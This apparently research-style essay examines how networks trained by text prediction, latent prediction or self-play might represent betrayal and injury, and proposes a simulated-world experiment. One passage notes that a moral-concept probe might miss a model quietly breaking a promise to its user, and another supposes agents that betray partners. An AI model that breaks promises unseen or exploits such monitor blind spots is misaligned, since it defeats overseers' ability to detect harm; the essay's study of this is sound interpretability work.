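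Linear storage raises a different difficulty for compound concepts. Suppose betrayal means attacking someone with whom one has a pact, and a network has one direction for "there is a pact" and another for "this is an attack", each with the value 0 or 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear prediction of betrayal is half the sum of the two values, minus 0.25.

| Pact | Attack | Betrayal | Best linear prediction |
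|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

A threshold at 0.5 classifies every case correctly, and the R² is 0.67. A linear classifier can therefore detect betrayal perfectly in a network that has never combined the two facts. To test whether the network has combined them, one can fit a linear regression, take its average output for attacks under a pact, subtract the averages for the two cases with only one fact, and add the average for the case with neither. Here the result is $0.75-0.25-0.25-0.25=0$. A network with a separate direction for betrayal would give 1. Like any probe, this test needs an untrained network as a baseline.

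The distinction may not matter for a monitor, as long as it can detect both facts. It does matter for the claim that the network has a concept of betrayal. It also matters for steering, because adding "pact" and "attack" separately would also change much else.

### Injury and betrayal under four kinds of training

The table applies the three premises to physical injury, which is often visible, and to betrayal, which depends on an understanding between people. Its entries are inferences from the proofs and experiments, and direct measurements support only those for text prediction.

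| Training | Physical injury | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Probably linear | Probably linear, but close to disobedience |
| Latent prediction on silent video | Visible damage probably readable; wrongness probably absent | Probably absent, except for the visible acts |
| Latent prediction on text | Probably readable | Depends on whether paired texts agree that it was betrayal |
| Self-play on reward | Own injuries probably readable; others' only if they affect the return | Probably only as a forecast of what others will do |

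Injury and betrayal both affect what comes next in a text. An injury makes words about hospitals and blame more likely, and a betrayal makes words about revenge and trust more likely. The clear features for physical suffering and the weak separation of loyalty suggest that injury is easier to read from a model's representations than betrayal.

In silent video, a limp lasts for many frames and helps predict how a person will move, so latent prediction favors keeping it. A blow lasts only a few frames and would be easier to lose. Neither shows whether someone was at fault. A staged fight may look like a real one, and an accidental fall may leave the same limp as a push. Betrayal is even harder to learn, because the promise may have been made long before the recording started. A network trained on enough film might learn that some people act together and then stop, but it would distinguish this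 from a friendly parting only if something else in training favored doing so.

The features that latent prediction learns from text depend on how one chooses the positive pairs. Suppose each pair consists of two independent accounts of the same event. Half the events are betrayals by majority verdict, and each account agrees with that verdict 80% of the time. If one codes the verdicts as $+1$ and $-1$, their correlation across accounts is $(2\times0.8-1)^2=0.36$. If the accounts report injuries correctly 98% of the time, the correlation for injury is $(2\times0.98-1)^2=0.92$. In the loss of Klindt and colleagues, a feature with correlation $\rho$ contributes $2(1-\rho)$, which is 1.28 for betrayal and 0.16 for injury. The hidden state would therefore encode injury long before betrayal. Two passages by one author would nearly always agree on the verdict, so drawing each pair from a single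 document would preserve the verdict, along with the author's style.

An agent that learns by self-play has a direct interest in its own injuries if they make it lose. Its interest in betrayal is narrower. Imagine a game in which trading with a partner earns 3 if the partner cooperates and costs 5 if the partner attacks, while refusing to trade earns nothing. If the partner attacks with probability $p$, trading is worth

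$$3(1-p)-5p=3-8p$$

A former ally who has broken a pact and a stranger who regularly raids may both attack with probability 0.6. Trading with either is worth −1.8, so the agent should refuse both and doesn't need to tell them apart. Trading with an ally who attacked by accident, and will do so again with probability 0.1, is worth 2.2, so the agent does need to distinguish this ally from the other two. Its hidden state would then encode "likely to attack", which correlates with betrayal but would also include ordinary enemies and exclude traitors who are no longer dangerous.

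The distinction could become useful in a richer game, for example one where third parties punish players who break pacts but leave ordinary raiders alone. The agent would then have to track who had promised what to predict the punishment. It can therefore learn something close to the human concept from reward, but only if the other players already behave as if they had that concept.

### Human text or the objective

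One reading of this evidence is that human text supplies moral structure, so any model that learns text well will have that structure, whatever loss it is trained on. The softmax proofs also hold when the target is not the next token, and word co-occurrence statistics alone can produce directions and circles. The moral measurements fit this reading too. In neither study did the foundations form the two groups that the theory predicts, one concerned with individuals and the other with holding social groups together. In 12 of Yu and colleagues' 14 models, for example, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the arrangement to the statistics of the training text. However, that study's test was too weak to rule out the two predicted groups, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three.

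If this reading is right, a masked or latent-prediction model trained on the same text should have similar moral directions. The calculation with two accounts shows how this prediction could fail, because a training objective can discard a judgement that the text contains.

The other reading is that a system trained on reward may keep only what affects its return. Dead cells in Hex are a small example of a concept that is simple for people but unimportant for winning. The AlphaZero agent for Hex represented them poorly and kept wasting moves on them. But a great deal can still affect an agent's return. A commenter on the low-dimensional values post observes that a simple reward function doesn't limit how complicated the learned values are, because the training data also shape them. An agent that pursues many goals among people would have to predict them, including what makes them feel betrayed.

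The two readings are compatible because the first is about systems that learn from text and the second is mainly about systems that never see text. They lead to different predictions for a model that learns from text and then trains for a long time on a reward that favours deception or harm. Elcock and colleagues found that reward training largely preserved directions such as refusal and power-seeking, but their rewards were for mathematics and programming. The first reading suggests that these directions would survive a bad reward because they remain useful for understanding people, while the second suggests that they would change wherever changing them increased the reward.

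### Representing a moral concept and acting on it

A system could represent betrayal perfectly and still not be loyal, just as a swindler needs an accurate idea of trust to exploit it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that confusion about what supervisors want is not the main obstacle to aligned behaviour in AI systems. On this view, the pressure towards simplicity helps a network stay capable in new situations more than it helps the network keep acting on human values.

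Consider two agents whose hidden states contain a number $c$ that is 1 when an available action would betray a partner and 0 otherwise. Both use a softmax to choose between betraying and staying loyal. When $c$ is 1, it lowers the score for betrayal by 2 in the first agent and raises it by 2 in the second. If the scores are otherwise equal, the first agent betrays its partner 12% of the time and the second 88%. A linear probe reads $c$ equally well in both.

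Millidge's essay allows for this gap between understanding and behaviour, since it treats learning a concept and attaching a positive or negative value to it as separate processes. The argument that values are easy to learn therefore supports optimism about whether models will understand them. Optimism about behaviour also requires the claim that training attaches the right value to each concept. The steering results show that moral directions influence how a model rates statements in a questionnaire, but not that they influence how it acts when harming someone would help it complete a task.

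The gap partly helps monitoring, because a monitor could track $c$ in either agent. But the measurements of moral foundations come from texts about other people's conduct. A probe that fires on a story about a traitor detects a topic, so it might fire when a model summarises a history book but not when the model quietly breaks a promise to its user. Detecting the second case requires testing the probe on the model's own actions, labelled by their effects on others.

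### The comparison that is missing

Published probes of moral or harm concepts in networks trained only on images are hard to find. None of the experiments on training objectives, or on agents trained through play, compares how a moral concept is represented under different objectives on matched data.

A simulated world would make such a comparison possible, because the experimenter would know every pact, attack and injury. Characters could trade, make agreements, hurt one another by accident or on purpose, and remember what others did. Each episode would exist both as silent video and as a text transcript. Researchers could then train networks of similar size and hidden-state width in five ways:

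- next-token prediction on the transcripts;
- masked prediction on the transcripts;
- latent prediction on the transcripts;
- latent prediction on the video;
- self-play on reward in the same world, with no transcripts.

One version of the transcripts would report only events, such as "Ana agreed to guard Ben's grain" and "Ana took Ben's grain". A second version would add human commentary that names betrayals and cruelty. If moral directions appeared only with the commentary, whatever the loss, they would come from the human judgements in the text. If they appeared with both versions under next-token prediction but with neither under latent prediction, they would depend on the loss. The self-play condition also needs two versions, one in which other characters punish broken pacts and one in which they forget them, to test whether a concept becomes readable once it affects the return.

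The probes should distinguish cases that look alike, such as an accidental injury and one caused by an assault, or an attack on an ally and the same attack on a stranger. Researchers would fit a probe for betrayal on one kind of pact, such as guarding grain, and test it on another, such as sharing a boat. The combination test for pact and attack would show whether a network represents betrayal itself or only its parts. Researchers should also include the usual baselines and a nonlinear probe.

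The last step would be to steer each network along its betrayal direction. If steering changed whether the self-play agents break their own pacts, that would link the representation to behavior. The video and transcript networks do not act, so we would instead test whether steering changes their predictions of what the victim will do next.
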